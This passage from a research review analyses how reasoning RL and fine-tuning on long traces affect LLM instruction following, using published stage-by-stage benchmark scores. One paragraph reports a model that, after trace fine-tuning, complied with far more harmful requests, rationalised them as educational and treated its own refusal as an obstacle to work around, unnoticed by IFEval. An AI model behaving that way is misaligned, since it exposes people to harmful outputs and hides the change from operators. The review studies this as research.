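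MathIF on its own is also weak evidence that fine-tuning does more harm than RL, so that claim depends on other experiments. The fine-tuned 7B model complied on 11 fewer prompts than the one trained by RL alone, which is within sampling error, though its soft accuracy was lower too (21.03% against 27.26%). Fine-tuning was clearly worse only than RL with the format reward, by 28 prompts. The two mathematics models showed no consistent difference between fine-tuning and RL.

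The low starting scores are a bigger problem. These base models hadn't gone through instruction training, and even the best complied on only one prompt in six. They had little instruction following to lose, and some of their compliance may have been accidental. A model that happens to write short answers will meet a 500-word limit whether or not the prompt includes one, and it will start to fail when training makes its answers longer.

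Starting from a base model may also exaggerate side effects. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B with RL on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The base model's average score on coding tests fell from 67.46 to 29.59, while the instruction-tuned model's fell only from 72.87 to 70.54. But after RL on ordinary mathematics problems, both lost about seven points, so instruction tuning doesn't always protect other skills.

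The Countdown results also show how much rule-following depends on what the reward covers. A solution must use every given number exactly once, and the base model often broke this rule, solving only 1.05% of the games. After RL on ordinary mathematics, it solved 0.04%. After RL on Countdown, where a solution that broke the rule earned no reward, it solved 76.61%. That gain includes better arithmetic search as well as better rule-following, but the outcome reward didn't stop the model from learning a rule that the checker enforced.

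Fu and colleagues trained models on plain mathematics problems, without the word limits and format rules that MathIF adds, so any loss of instruction following came from drift in shared weights. They didn't try to reverse the loss with a later stage of instruction-following training. Developers do try this, and in *Rufus-Air* (2026) the IFEval score rose from 88.33 to 95.4 over a series of RL stages that began with reasoning RL.

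### Response length

Another experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that the length of the reasoning matters more than the outcome reward. They continued RL on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and varied only the maximum response length. They cut off longer responses and gave them no reward.

| Maximum length during RL | MathIF hard accuracy (%) | Average mathematics score |
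|---|---|---|
| No further RL | 17.14 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 39.82 |

Raising the limit from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens lowered hard accuracy from 19.05% to 14.29% and raised the mathematics score by 11 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that a longer trace puts more text between the instruction and the final answer, which makes the model less likely to follow the instruction. The drop in hard accuracy amounts to 20 prompts and is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Compliance was also marginally higher at 4,000 tokens than at 2,000, so the decline was not steady.

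If the pattern is real, it counts against the idea that an outcome reward must reduce compliance. All four runs rewarded correct answers, yet compliance ended slightly above its starting point with the shortest limit and below it with the longest. The run with a limit of 4,000 tokens gained almost four points in mathematics and complied on one prompt fewer than before training. The run with a limit of 8,000 tokens complied on 11 fewer prompts than the 4,000-token run, with no further gain in mathematics. For this model, at least, the trade-off between reasoning and compliance depended heavily on the token limit, which the developer controls.

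### IFEval scores while RL trains another skill

Experiments that track IFEval while RL trains a model on another task are better evidence about RL, because their starting models already follow most instructions and so have more of this ability to lose. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a finished model, on competitive programming. They compared GRPO with their method, SDPO, in which the model re-evaluates each attempt after seeing an error message or a correct solution and learns from how its predictions change. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the model on successful solutions it had written with the help of such feedback.

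Two other groups trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics: Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, and Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. Both compared GRPO with fine-tuning on solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Their IFEval scores for Qwen3-14B-Base before this training differ by five points, so scores are comparable only within a table row.

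| Experiment | Skill trained | IFEval before | After RL | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | Programming | 83.9 | 82.2 (GRPO), 83.2 (SDPO) | 83.7 |
| Huan and colleagues | Mathematics | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Ren and colleagues | Mathematics | 64.2 | 65.9 and 69.7 (two format rewards) | 68.9 |

The RL result from Huan and colleagues is the most informative, because their model learned the most. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.0 to 55.7, and its IFEval score didn't fall. Ren and colleagues' RL runs reached only 19.7 and 17.0 on the same competition, so it is less surprising that they didn't reduce instruction following.

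In Hübotter and colleagues' experiment, a short GRPO run of about 80 training steps raised the model's programming score from 27.9 to 41.2. Its IFEval score fell by 1.7 points, which is within that test's sampling error of about three points. Its score fell more, from 13.7 to 10.8, on a test in which a judge compares answers to creative writing requests, so format tests like IFEval may miss some of the side effects.

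These experiments show little sign that models of 8 to 14 billion parameters get worse at following format instructions, as both versions of the structural view require. This doesn't refute the structural view, because most of IFEval's instructions are neutral. But it does mean that the poor format scores of many reasoning models need another explanation, and imitation is the obvious candidate.

### Why imitation does more damage, and how long it lasts

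The model that Huan and colleagues fine-tuned on long solutions did about as well in mathematics as their RL model but scored 27.7 points lower on IFEval. Ren and colleagues reproduced much of this drop and found that it was partly due to stopping training too early. After a single pass through 20,480 solutions, their model scored 54.3 on IFEval, or 40.5 with a lower learning rate. They then trained for eight passes with three random seeds. The average IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 35.6 within the first 20 of 640 steps and recovered to 68.4 by the end.

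The drop in compliance seems to have happened because responses grew too long to finish. On IFEval prompts, the average response grew from 3,700 tokens to 28,300 at the low point, close to the limit of 32,768, and then shrank back to 3,800. Many responses at the low point presumably never reached a finished answer. Early in training, the model had learned to write long reasoning but not how to end it. A low compliance score at that stage is weak evidence that the model gives instructions less weight than correct answers.

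Recovery was common but not universal:

- Qwen2.5-7B, the general model that lost the most in Fu and colleagues' experiment, fell from 41.1 to 29.3 and recovered to 40.2.
- Gemma3-27B, the largest model they trained, fell from 36.2 to 28.1 and ended at 38.5.
- Granite-4.1-8B fell from 55.2 to 26.5 and had only climbed back to 42.3 when training ended.
- Qwen3-14B lost its gains again under a high learning rate that never decayed, and ended at 49.5 after 16 passes.

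Fu and colleagues scored only the end of training, so their fine-tuned models may still have been in the dip.

To separate the effect of reasoning from that of mathematics, Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned five models on the same problems and final solutions, with and without the reasoning traces. In all five, the version trained with traces scored 3 to 8 points lower on IFEval. Qwen3-14B scored 68.9 on IFEval with traces and 71.7 without, while its AIME 2024 scores were 66.0 with traces and 17.0 without. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that learning to reason at length causes a lasting loss of instruction following, although the models learned by imitation and not from an outcome reward. Among the four Qwen3 models, the largest had the smallest loss. Huan and colleagues also fine-tuned a version on solutions without thinking, and its IFEval score fell to 41.4, so leaving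 out the traces doesn't always preserve instruction following.

Format scores can also recover while other kinds of restraint don't. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests and counted how often the answers fully complied. The rate for Qwen3-14B rose from 20.0% to 53.7% after fine-tuning with traces, but only to 23.3% without them. The model trained with traces often justified answering, for example by calling the request educational. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat its own refusal as another obstacle to work around. An operator who relies on prohibitions couldn't detect this change from the model's restored IFEval score.

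The source of the text that a model imitates seems to matter a lot. Hübotter and colleagues' model, fine-tuned on its own solutions, lost just 0.2 points on IFEval, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting when a model is fine-tuned on text that RL produced. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal explain this by arguing that a model forgets more the further training moves its outputs from where they started, measured by KL divergence on the new task. When they fine-tuned a model on a target built to be as close as possible to the starting model, it forgot even less than under RL. So fine-tuning isn't inherently harmful, and a developer could avoid much of the forgetting by choosing the examples carefully.

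Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Retaining by Doing*, which used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that RL preserved more of the original model's circuits, the groups of components that perform particular computations. But RL also learned the new task more slowly, so part of its advantage may come from changing the model less in general.

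### Longer RL

If RL spares old skills because it stays close to the starting model, the protection could wear off as training continues. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It trained models that handle both images and text on a series of reasoning tasks, and found that RL still caused catastrophic forgetting of the earlier tasks. It also points out that some recent RL methods have dropped the penalty for moving away from a reference model, so that the model can learn more.

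*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that a model can lose abilities during prolonged RL even when the set of problems never changes. The model trains on its own attempts, which change as it does, until it no longer practises some of what it could do before. An average score can hide this because newly solved problems offset forgotten ones. Instruction following could be lost in the same way, since the model practises it only if its training problems contain instructions. Replaying the model's earlier successes reduced the forgetting, and final accuracy matched or exceeded that of standard RL. If that remedy also works for instruction following, preventing the loss would require continual replay during RL but wouldn't have to reduce reasoning ability.

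## Developers' stage-by-stage scores: does the loss go away?

Some developers test a model after each stage of training and publish the scores. In the pipelines described here, the finished reasoning models follow format instructions about as well as comparable conversational models, so the loss goes away on these tests. Reasoning RL also seems to have caused little of the loss, since compliance barely changed where developers scored a model just before and just after it. The largest single drop came from training on human preferences. Restoring compliance sometimes lowered mathematics or programming scores by a few points, though one developer recovered them with further training.

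### Qwen3-32B

The scores below, from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, track Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model through the last three stages of training, with thinking on. LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems. The Qwen team built the length and tool tests itself. The length test measures how closely a piece of creative writing matches a requested length, and the tool test checks whether the model picks the right tool and calls it in the right format.

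| Test | After reasoning RL | After thinking mode fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Multi-IF | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| Length control | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| Tool use | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

The final IFEval score of 85.0 is above the 79.5 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the team's previous conversational model of that size, and the lead on Multi-IF is larger (73.0 against 63.2). The comparison favors the newer model, which had twice as much pretraining data. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the strong structural view that no later stage can bring a reasoning model back to the level of a conversational one. Length instructions are an exception. The finished model scored 87.3 on the length test with thinking off, so the late stages closed less than half of the gap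 there.

The Qwen team published no scores from before reasoning RL, so we can't tell from these scores what caused the low start of 73.0. It could be the result of the RL, the imitation stage before it, or neither. Post-training had concentrated on reasoning up to that point, so the model may never have followed instructions any better. In that case, the late stages taught it the skill for the first time rather than restoring it.

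IFEval with thinking on rose by 5.4 points during thinking mode fusion, even though the instruction-following examples in that stage had no reasoning trace. The examples with a trace were the reasoning model's own answers to problems from the first stage of post-training. Compliance that the model learned without reasoning apparently carried over to answers with reasoning, as one would expect if the skill was missing or dormant and nothing in the reasoning habit interfered with it.

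The Qwen team accepted lower scores in mathematics and programming in exchange for versatility. It's less clear that training the model to follow instructions caused the drops. Of the 2.4 points lost on AIME 2024, 1.9 were lost during thinking mode fusion and only 0.5 during general RL, the stage that rewards following instructions. The competition has 30 problems, so even the whole drop amounts to less than one problem, averaged over 64 attempts at each. Programming lost 1.2 points during thinking mode fusion and 1.5 during general RL. General RL also trained many other abilities, which could account for part of the loss.

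One of the team's tests measures steerability more closely than IFEval does. Qwen3 lets a user switch thinking on or off with a flag in the prompt, and the test inserts these flags at various points in a conversation to check whether the model obeys the latest one. The score rose from 88.7 after thinking mode fusion to 98.9 after general RL. The switch matters to operators who pay for every token, and training for it directly made it nearly reliable.

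### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published scores for R1-Zero, for the final R1 and for three checkpoints in between. The Codeforces rating measures skill in competitive programming.

| Checkpoint | Training that produced it | IFEval | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL alone | 46.6 | 77.9 | 1444 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational reasoning examples | 71.7 | 59.0 | 1534 |
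| Dev2 | Reasoning RL | 72.0 | 74.0 | 1687 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 1746 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general tasks | 83.3 | 79.8 | 2029 |

These scores come from more than one line of training, so they don't show a single model losing instruction following to RL and slowly regaining it. R1-Zero never had any instruction tuning, and the published scores don't include its base model, so its 46.6 may not be a loss at all. The rise from 46.6 to 71.7 compares two separately trained models, because DeepSeek started R1 from the same base model rather than from R1-Zero. The fine-tuning behind Dev3 also started again from the base model instead of continuing from Dev2.

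In the two remaining steps, training continued from the previous checkpoint. The first, from Dev1 to Dev2, was reasoning RL, which raised the AIME score by 15 points and barely changed IFEval (71.7 to 72.0). *DeepSeek-R1* likewise concludes that reasoning RL had "limited influence" on tests of what users prefer. If outcome rewards eroded compliance with ordinary format instructions, a gain of that size in mathematics should have come with a visible drop in IFEval, which had plenty of room to fall from 72.

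The reward at this stage wasn't based purely on outcomes, though, because DeepSeek added a bonus to stop the model from mixing Chinese and English. The bonus equaled the share of words in the reasoning trace that were in the target language. In a separate comparison, it slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the traces easier to read. So a rule about how to do the task lowered performance even here, but this rule applies to the reasoning itself, so it is more likely to conflict with solving the problem than IFEval's instructions are.

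The last step, from Dev3 to R1, raised IFEval by 5.2 points, AIME by 1.7 and the Codeforces rating by 283. In Qwen3's general RL, by contrast, programming scores fell as instruction following improved. A plausible reason is that DeepSeek kept reasoning problems in the final round, whereas the Qwen team doesn't list mathematics or competitive programming among the targets of its general RL. If so, Qwen3's programming scores fell slightly because it was no longer being trained on such problems, and a developer could avoid most of that loss by mixing reasoning problems with general tasks.

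R1 still finished slightly below DeepSeek-V3, a conversational model built on the same base model. In the Qwen team's comparison, R1 scored 83.3 on IFEval and V3 scored 86.1, a 2.8-point difference that is within the test's sampling error. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8 and V3 scored 39.2, so any loss in R1's format compliance was very small compared with its gain in mathematics.

### Nemotron-Cascade

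The most useful stage scores come from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models, because Wang and colleagues trained one skill at a time and ran the same tests after every stage. The scores below are for their 8-billion-parameter thinking model, and the two compliance scores average eight attempts per prompt. ArenaHard uses a judge model to compare answers to difficult user requests, as a proxy for human preference.

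| After | IFEval | IFBench | ArenaHard | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.3 | 23.2 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| Preference training | 45.5 | 23.9 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 |
| IF-RL | 83.3 | 42.1 | 86.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics RL | 84.7 | 39.8 | 84.0 | 80.2 | 68.1 |
| Code RL | 83.1 | 41.8 | 85.4 | 81.8 | 71.0 |
| Software-engineering RL | 83.7 | 41.4 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 71.4 |

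Preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), lowered the IFEval score by 20.8 points in about 800 steps. The reward came from a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 82,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The IFBench score didn't fall, which fits the developers' main explanation that their training prompts resembled IFEval's. But this is only weak support, because IFBench's score of 23 had much less room to fall than IFEval's 66.

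The three reasoning stages at the end barely changed compliance. IFEval went from 83.3 to 83.7 across them, while AIME 2025 rose by nine points. On IFEval, a 14-billion-parameter model trained in the same way went from 81.3 to 81.9, and an 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without thinking went from 90.4 to 90.2. The 8-billion-parameter result is weaker evidence because the developers measured IFEval with thinking off but trained the model on mathematics with thinking on. IFBench scores changed by about one point or less from start to finish in all three models.

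If the weak structural view is right, each extension of reasoning RL should reopen the gap. The developers closed the gap before running three rounds of reasoning RL, and it stayed closed. Nothing in the set-up obviously protected compliance. They had removed the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and for the 8-billion-parameter models they raised the length limit in mathematics training from 24,000 tokens to 40,000. In a much smaller model tested on mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues had found lower compliance after RL with longer limits, but that pattern didn't recur here on IFEval.

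IF-RL lowered AIME 2025 by 2.8 points and LiveCodeBench by 1.4, apparently because it shortened the reasoning and made the model's attempts less varied. Later mathematics and code training more than made up for both losses. Wang and colleagues also tried mathematics RL directly on the model from the preference stage, without IF-RL in between, and got "very similar results." This is about as close to a control as published pipelines come, and it suggests that learning to follow instructions didn't limit how good the model could later become at mathematics. The only lasting loss these tests detected was on ArenaHard, which measures how much a judge likes the answers. That score fell from 89.9 to 86.3 during IF-RL and finished at 85.8.

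### The combined reward

That price would have been higher with a simpler reward. In early experiments, the developers rewarded responses only for passing a program that checked the constraints, and ArenaHard suffered. A bad summary of under 300 words earned as much as a good one. For the thinking models, they therefore combined the checker with the preference score:

reward = 1 + sigmoid(z) if the response meets the constraints, and 0 if it doesn't

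Here z is the response's preference score relative to the rest of its group, in standard deviations, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A compliant response receives a reward between 1 and 2, depending on its quality, while a violating response receives 0 regardless of quality.

Take a group of four responses, two compliant and two not, with one good answer (z = 1) and one poor answer (z = −1) in each pair. GRPO would assign these advantages:

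| Response | Preference score alone | Checker alone | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, good | +1 | +1 | +1.28 |
| Compliant, poor | −1 | +1 | +0.68 |
| Violating, good | +1 | −1 | −0.98 |
| Violating, poor | −1 | −1 | −0.98 |

Training on the preference score alone doesn't reward compliance in this group, and it would reduce compliance wherever violating answers tend to please more. The checker alone doesn't measure quality. The combined reward puts compliance first and uses quality to rank the compliant answers. Adding the two scores would also put every compliant answer ahead of every violating one. But in a group where all the responses break the rule, the sum would still reward the most pleasing of them, so the model would learn to write more pleasing answers that violate the instruction. The combined reward avoids this because such a group provides no training signal.

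Whether a rule lowers performance can also depend on the size of the penalty for breaking it. Wang and colleagues penalised solutions that switched language partway through. In mathematics, they scored such a solution −1 and a wrong answer 0. The same penalty hurt programming performance, so there they scored a switch 0, the same as any other failure. They suspect the harm came from hard problems on which every response was either wrong or mixed languages. With a penalty of −1, a wrong answer in one language would then score highest in the group, and training would reinforce it.

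### Why the order of stages mattered

In an early version of the pipeline, the NVIDIA team trained mathematics and code first, and preferences and instruction following last. They later moved preference training to the front because it reduced rambling and repetition, which gave mathematics training a better starting point and let it finish in fewer steps. IF-RL then had to come after preference training, which had damaged instruction following and could have undone its gains. IF-RL also had to come before mathematics and code training, so that they could restore the longer and more varied reasoning that IF-RL suppressed.

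For the model with both modes, the developers also limited the conflict by applying preference training in both modes but IF-RL only with thinking off. The model still reached 85.3 on IFEval with thinking on. When they reversed the two stages, the results were much worse.

The reversed order worked a few months later. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any token. Its training put IF-RL first and preference training several stages later. This order was possible because the preference reward now came from a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment. Training against it had a "negligible impact" on instruction-following scores. The earlier team had predicted that a stronger reward model of this kind would ease the problem.

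This supports the transient view. The worst loss of compliance in any of these pipelines came from a flawed reward model, and it largely disappeared when the developers replaced that model. But it also means that no fixed order of stages guarantees compliance. Yang and colleagues write that the best order depends on how the model behaves and changes during training, so developers may have to find a new order for each generation.

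### Two later pipelines

The successor's IFBench score was 83.13 after IF-RL and 82.9 at the end of training, a difference of less than one prompt out of 300. Six more stages took place between the two measurements, including RL on science questions, tool use, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering. This stability is stronger evidence than a stable IFEval score would be.

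Between the two endpoints, though, Yang and colleagues saw "noticeable fluctuations" in the scores. They added a stage to even these out, in which the model learns from its own best earlier checkpoints. Their teacher for mathematics was the checkpoint from before any RL, which suggests that the early RL stages, including IF-RL, had reduced mathematical ability somewhat. In a test on mathematics alone, this method raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher. On the weak structural view, needing such extra training is itself a drawback, but the stage was short here, usually taking 40 to 50 steps, compared with about 180 for IF-RL.

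Another NVIDIA model, Nemotron-3-Nano, started from the same base model and used the same instruction-following data, apart from light cleaning. It scored 71.5 on IFBench, more than 11 points lower. The base model and instruction data can't account for the gap, so it must come from the rest of the training recipe. The order of stages may explain only part of it, because the fine-tuning data and much else also differed.

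In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) extended the RL run of their 32-billion-parameter thinking model. The longer run raised its score by about 4 points on IFEval and 20 on IFBench, but lowered it by about 5 on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how much a judge likes the answers. The final model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 93.8 on IFEval, 68.1 on IFBench and 78.1 on AIME 2025. Its training mix covered instruction following and general conversation as well as mathematics and code, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of outcome rewards alone. But it is what the transient view predicts for a developer who builds a set of instruction tasks once and keeps it in the mix.

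Qwen3's recovery looks less complete in the same comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, where Qwen3-32B scored 86.5 on IFEval but only 37.3 on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints. The late stages may have taught it little beyond IFEval's kinds of instruction. But reasoning training can't be the main reason for the low IFBench score, because the conversational Qwen2.5-32B did no better, with 36.7.

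### The return to separate models

In July 2025, a few months after releasing Qwen3 as a single model with two modes, the Qwen team went back to separate thinking and conversational versions. If one model can't both reason and converse well, that seems to support the structural view.

Wang and colleagues attribute the change to reasoning performance. A model with both modes tended to do worse with thinking on than a model built only for thinking. On LiveCodeBench, the July thinking version of Qwen's largest model scored 78.7, compared with 67.3 for the earlier two-mode version. But the two versions were months apart, so other improvements in training could explain part of the difference. OpenAI's GPT-5 also launched with separate conversational and reasoning models and routed requests between them, although OpenAI said it aimed to merge them eventually.

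A controlled comparison suggests that the split is avoidable, at least in small models. Wang and colleagues trained a two-mode model and a thinking-only model, both with 8 billion parameters, on the same reasoning data. They gave the two-mode model paired answers to the same general prompts, one with thinking and one without, and divided each batch of preference training equally between the modes. The two-mode model finished with 80.1 on AIME 2025 and 71.1 on LiveCodeBench, against 81.4 and 71.4 for the thinking-only model. Its deficit in software engineering shrank from four points after fine-tuning to 1.3 by the end of RL.

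In any case, the split is between quick answers and long reasoning, and a dedicated thinking model still has to follow its operator's instructions. Olmo 3 also comes in separate versions, and Ettinger and colleagues cite speed, brevity and running cost as the reasons for the conversational one. A developer might well separate the two even if reasoning training did no harm to compliance.

### Weaknesses of the published scores

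The tables give scores for only one checkpoint per stage, chosen by the developers. Ettinger and colleagues ran every post-training stage several times with different settings before choosing. Wang and colleagues attribute most small changes between stages to the choice of checkpoint and to noise in the tests. Changes of one or two points, including the small rises after reasoning RL, are therefore too small to interpret. None of the developers published a second model that skipped reasoning RL but had all the other training, which would be needed to measure how much reasoning RL reduced compliance.

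Developers also choose which tests and scores to report. Only the Qwen team can rerun its in-house length and tool tests. The headline IFEval and IFBench scores for Nemotron-Cascade's two-mode model are from whichever mode scored higher. The choice of test can also change which model looks better. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scores well above Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size, on IFBench (82.9 against 70.2), but well below it on MultiChallenge (45.3 against 60.0), which tests, among other things, whether a model keeps to earlier instructions over a long conversation.

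The training data inflate IFEval gains in particular. For IF-RL, Wang and colleagues used about 100,000 prompts with constraints drawn from IFEval's list of types, and added the training set that accompanies IFBench. In the 8-billion-parameter thinking model, IF-RL raised scores by 37.8 points on IFEval and by 18.2 on IFBench, whose test constraints differ from those in its training set. The IFBench gain is probably the better guide to what an operator with unusual rules would notice.

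Finally, few of IFEval's prompts involve difficult problems, so they rarely test compliance when it is most likely to slip. Qwen3-14B, which learned from larger Qwen3 models that had been through every stage of the pipeline, scored 85.4 on IFEval with thinking on, but it met every constraint on only half of MathIF's mathematics problems.

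## Comparing the same model with and without thinking

Comparing one model's answers with and without a reasoning trace shows how reasoning at length affects compliance, because the weights are the same in both modes. The effect on format instructions is usually small. Thinking lowers Qwen3 models' IFEval scores by 0.55 to 3.52 points and slightly helps some models from another family. Larger losses appear when researchers prompt ordinary models to reason, or force reasoning models to think for longer than they normally would, but those interventions may cause some of the loss themselves.

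### What switching thinking off can isolate

A reasoning model and a conversational model differ both in their training and in how much they write before answering. Switching thinking on and off in one model removes the first difference. If the model follows instructions less well with thinking on, the cause is how it answers in that mode. But if reasoning RL weakened instruction following in the weights generally, both modes would be worse, so a small gap between them doesn't show that the training did no harm.

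The comparison is also imperfect because a model may still reason with thinking off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off mode of models like Qwen3 as a softened form of thinking, and *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B wrote 4,062 tokens per AIME 2024 problem with thinking off, against 11,394 with it on. This probably matters less for IFEval, where the same model's median answer was about 170 words in either mode, too short to contain much hidden reasoning. Developers also train the two modes on different data. In Qwen3's thinking mode fusion, none of the instruction-following examples had a reasoning trace, so an advantage for the off mode could come from extra practice at following instructions.

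### Drops when ordinary models reason on request

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, reported some of the largest losses. They tested 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 prompts in which some constraints depend on others. Each model answered once directly and once when prompted to think step by step about the constraints. In the main IFEval results, reasoning lowered the scores of 12 of 13 models, and the median drop was 5.9 points. Llama-3-8B lost the most, falling from 75.2 to 59.0, while Mixtral rose from 53.0 to 56.4. Every model did worse on ComplexBench, though DeepSeek-V3 lost only 0.1 points.

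These results are weak evidence about reasoning models because most of the models were conversational ones that reasoned only when prompted to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a built-in thinking mode, and turning it on lowered its IFEval score from 90.6 to 90.2 and its ComplexBench score from 69.8 to 69.0. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also read the cases where reasoning changed the outcome. Reasoning often helped with structure and exact wording. When asked to end a cover letter with a phone number and nothing after it, Claude added a full stop if it answered directly but left it out after reasoning about the rule. Reasoning hurt when the model planned the content but neglected a simple rule, or when it added something seemingly helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

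Some of the recorded failures are debatable, though. In one published example, the model had to write an Italian haiku without commas. The haiku had none, but the response failed because the reasoning before it contained commas. In another, the model had to repeat a request and use no commas. The answer with thinking copied one more sentence of the request than the direct answer did, and that sentence contained a comma. If such cases are common, the measured drops overstate how much reasoning harms the answers themselves.

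### Small average changes in Qwen3

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports a cleaner test, in which five Qwen3 models answered the same prompts with and without thinking, and only the final answer counted. The table gives the percentage of IFEval prompts on which each model met every constraint in each mode, and the percentage on which it did so in only one mode.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change | Passed only with thinking | Passed only without |
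|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

All five changes are negative, but none is statistically significant on its own. Of four Hunyuan models from the Chinese company Tencent, three improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points with thinking on and the fourth didn't change. Other details of the set-up seem to matter more than whether thinking is on. In Senthil Kumar's test, which used greedy decoding (always picking the most probable next token), Qwen3-32B with thinking on scored 11 points lower than in the Qwen team's own test.

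The small averages conceal a lot of movement, since between 10% and 20% of prompts passed in one mode and failed in the other. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types of instruction into three groups according to how they changed:

- **Planning** (5 types) improved with thinking. These instructions require counting or coordination across the whole answer, such as a minimum number of words or a limit on how often a letter appears.
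- **Precision** (9 types) got worse. These depend on exact form, so one stray character can break them. Examples are writing only in lower case, using no commas, and ending with a given phrase.
- **Neutral** (11 types) showed no stable direction.

The groups were based on the Qwen3 results, so the split within Qwen3 isn't independent evidence for them. But Senthil Kumar then applied the same groups to Hunyuan, and all four models showed the same pattern, with planning instructions improving by 10.6 to 20.1 points and precision instructions falling by 5.3 to 9.6. The two families had opposite overall results, apparently because the sizes of these gains and losses differed between them.

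Longer answers could explain the losses on precision, because every extra sentence is another chance to break an instruction. Across the Qwen3 models, scores on precision instructions fell by 8.5 points with thinking on. When Senthil Kumar kept only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the fall shrank to between 1.6 and 2.3 points, while the planning gain stayed at about 4 or 5 points. Length therefore seems to account for most of the loss, but matching by length may also remove real failures. A model that ignores an instruction to give two different responses will write a shorter answer as a result, so the matched comparison leaves that failure out.

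### When the plan doesn't reach the answer

Reasoning about an instruction doesn't guarantee that the answer follows it. Senthil Kumar used a small search-ranking model to score how relevant each part of a reasoning trace was to the instruction. For planning instructions, relevance had almost no correlation with compliance (about 0.02). Average relevance was highest in the 39 cases where the model failed with thinking on but passed with it off.

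Qwen3-1.7B was asked for two poems totalling at least 300 words. It planned 150 words for each and ended its answer with "Word count: 300", but the answer had 247 words. Qwen3-4B had to write a staff evaluation form using the letter "i" fewer than six times. It counted the letter through much of its trace and gave a total of five, but the finished form contained 69. These look like failures of counting and execution. Neither trace suggests that the model put the task ahead of the instruction, as we would expect to see under the structural view.

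The study's last experiment used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find where a difference arises. Senthil Kumar took cases that passed in one mode and failed in the other. He copied the values that one part of the network had computed for the prompt in the passing mode into the failing mode, which then answered again. At least one patch fixed the answer in 52% of the 156 precision cases and 31% of the 59 planning cases. Senthil Kumar interprets this to mean that the information needed for exact form is often available before reasoning begins, whereas some planning gains depend on the reasoning trace.

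A simpler explanation may be that the patched runs were little more than reruns. The prompts for the two modes are identical except that the off mode adds an empty reasoning block at the end. Because these models process each token using only the tokens before it, the copied values should be almost the same in both modes. Tiny rounding differences can still grow over a long response and change the result. This would explain why the choice of layer or component hardly mattered, and why precision cases, which involved rewriting a whole trace, changed more often. If this is right, the patching doesn't locate the cause of the failures, and many of the flips between modes are due to chance.

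### Does a long trace distract the model from the instruction?

Fu and colleagues attribute worse instruction following to the distance that a long reasoning trace puts between the instruction and the answer. One way to check this is to measure the model's attention. When a transformer generates a token, it distributes attention weights that sum to one over all the earlier tokens. Li and colleagues defined constraint attention as the weight on the tokens that state the constraints, averaged over those tokens and over the network's attention heads and layers. In two small models, constraint attention during the answer was usually lower if the model had reasoned first. The drop was larger on average when reasoning had reduced compliance.

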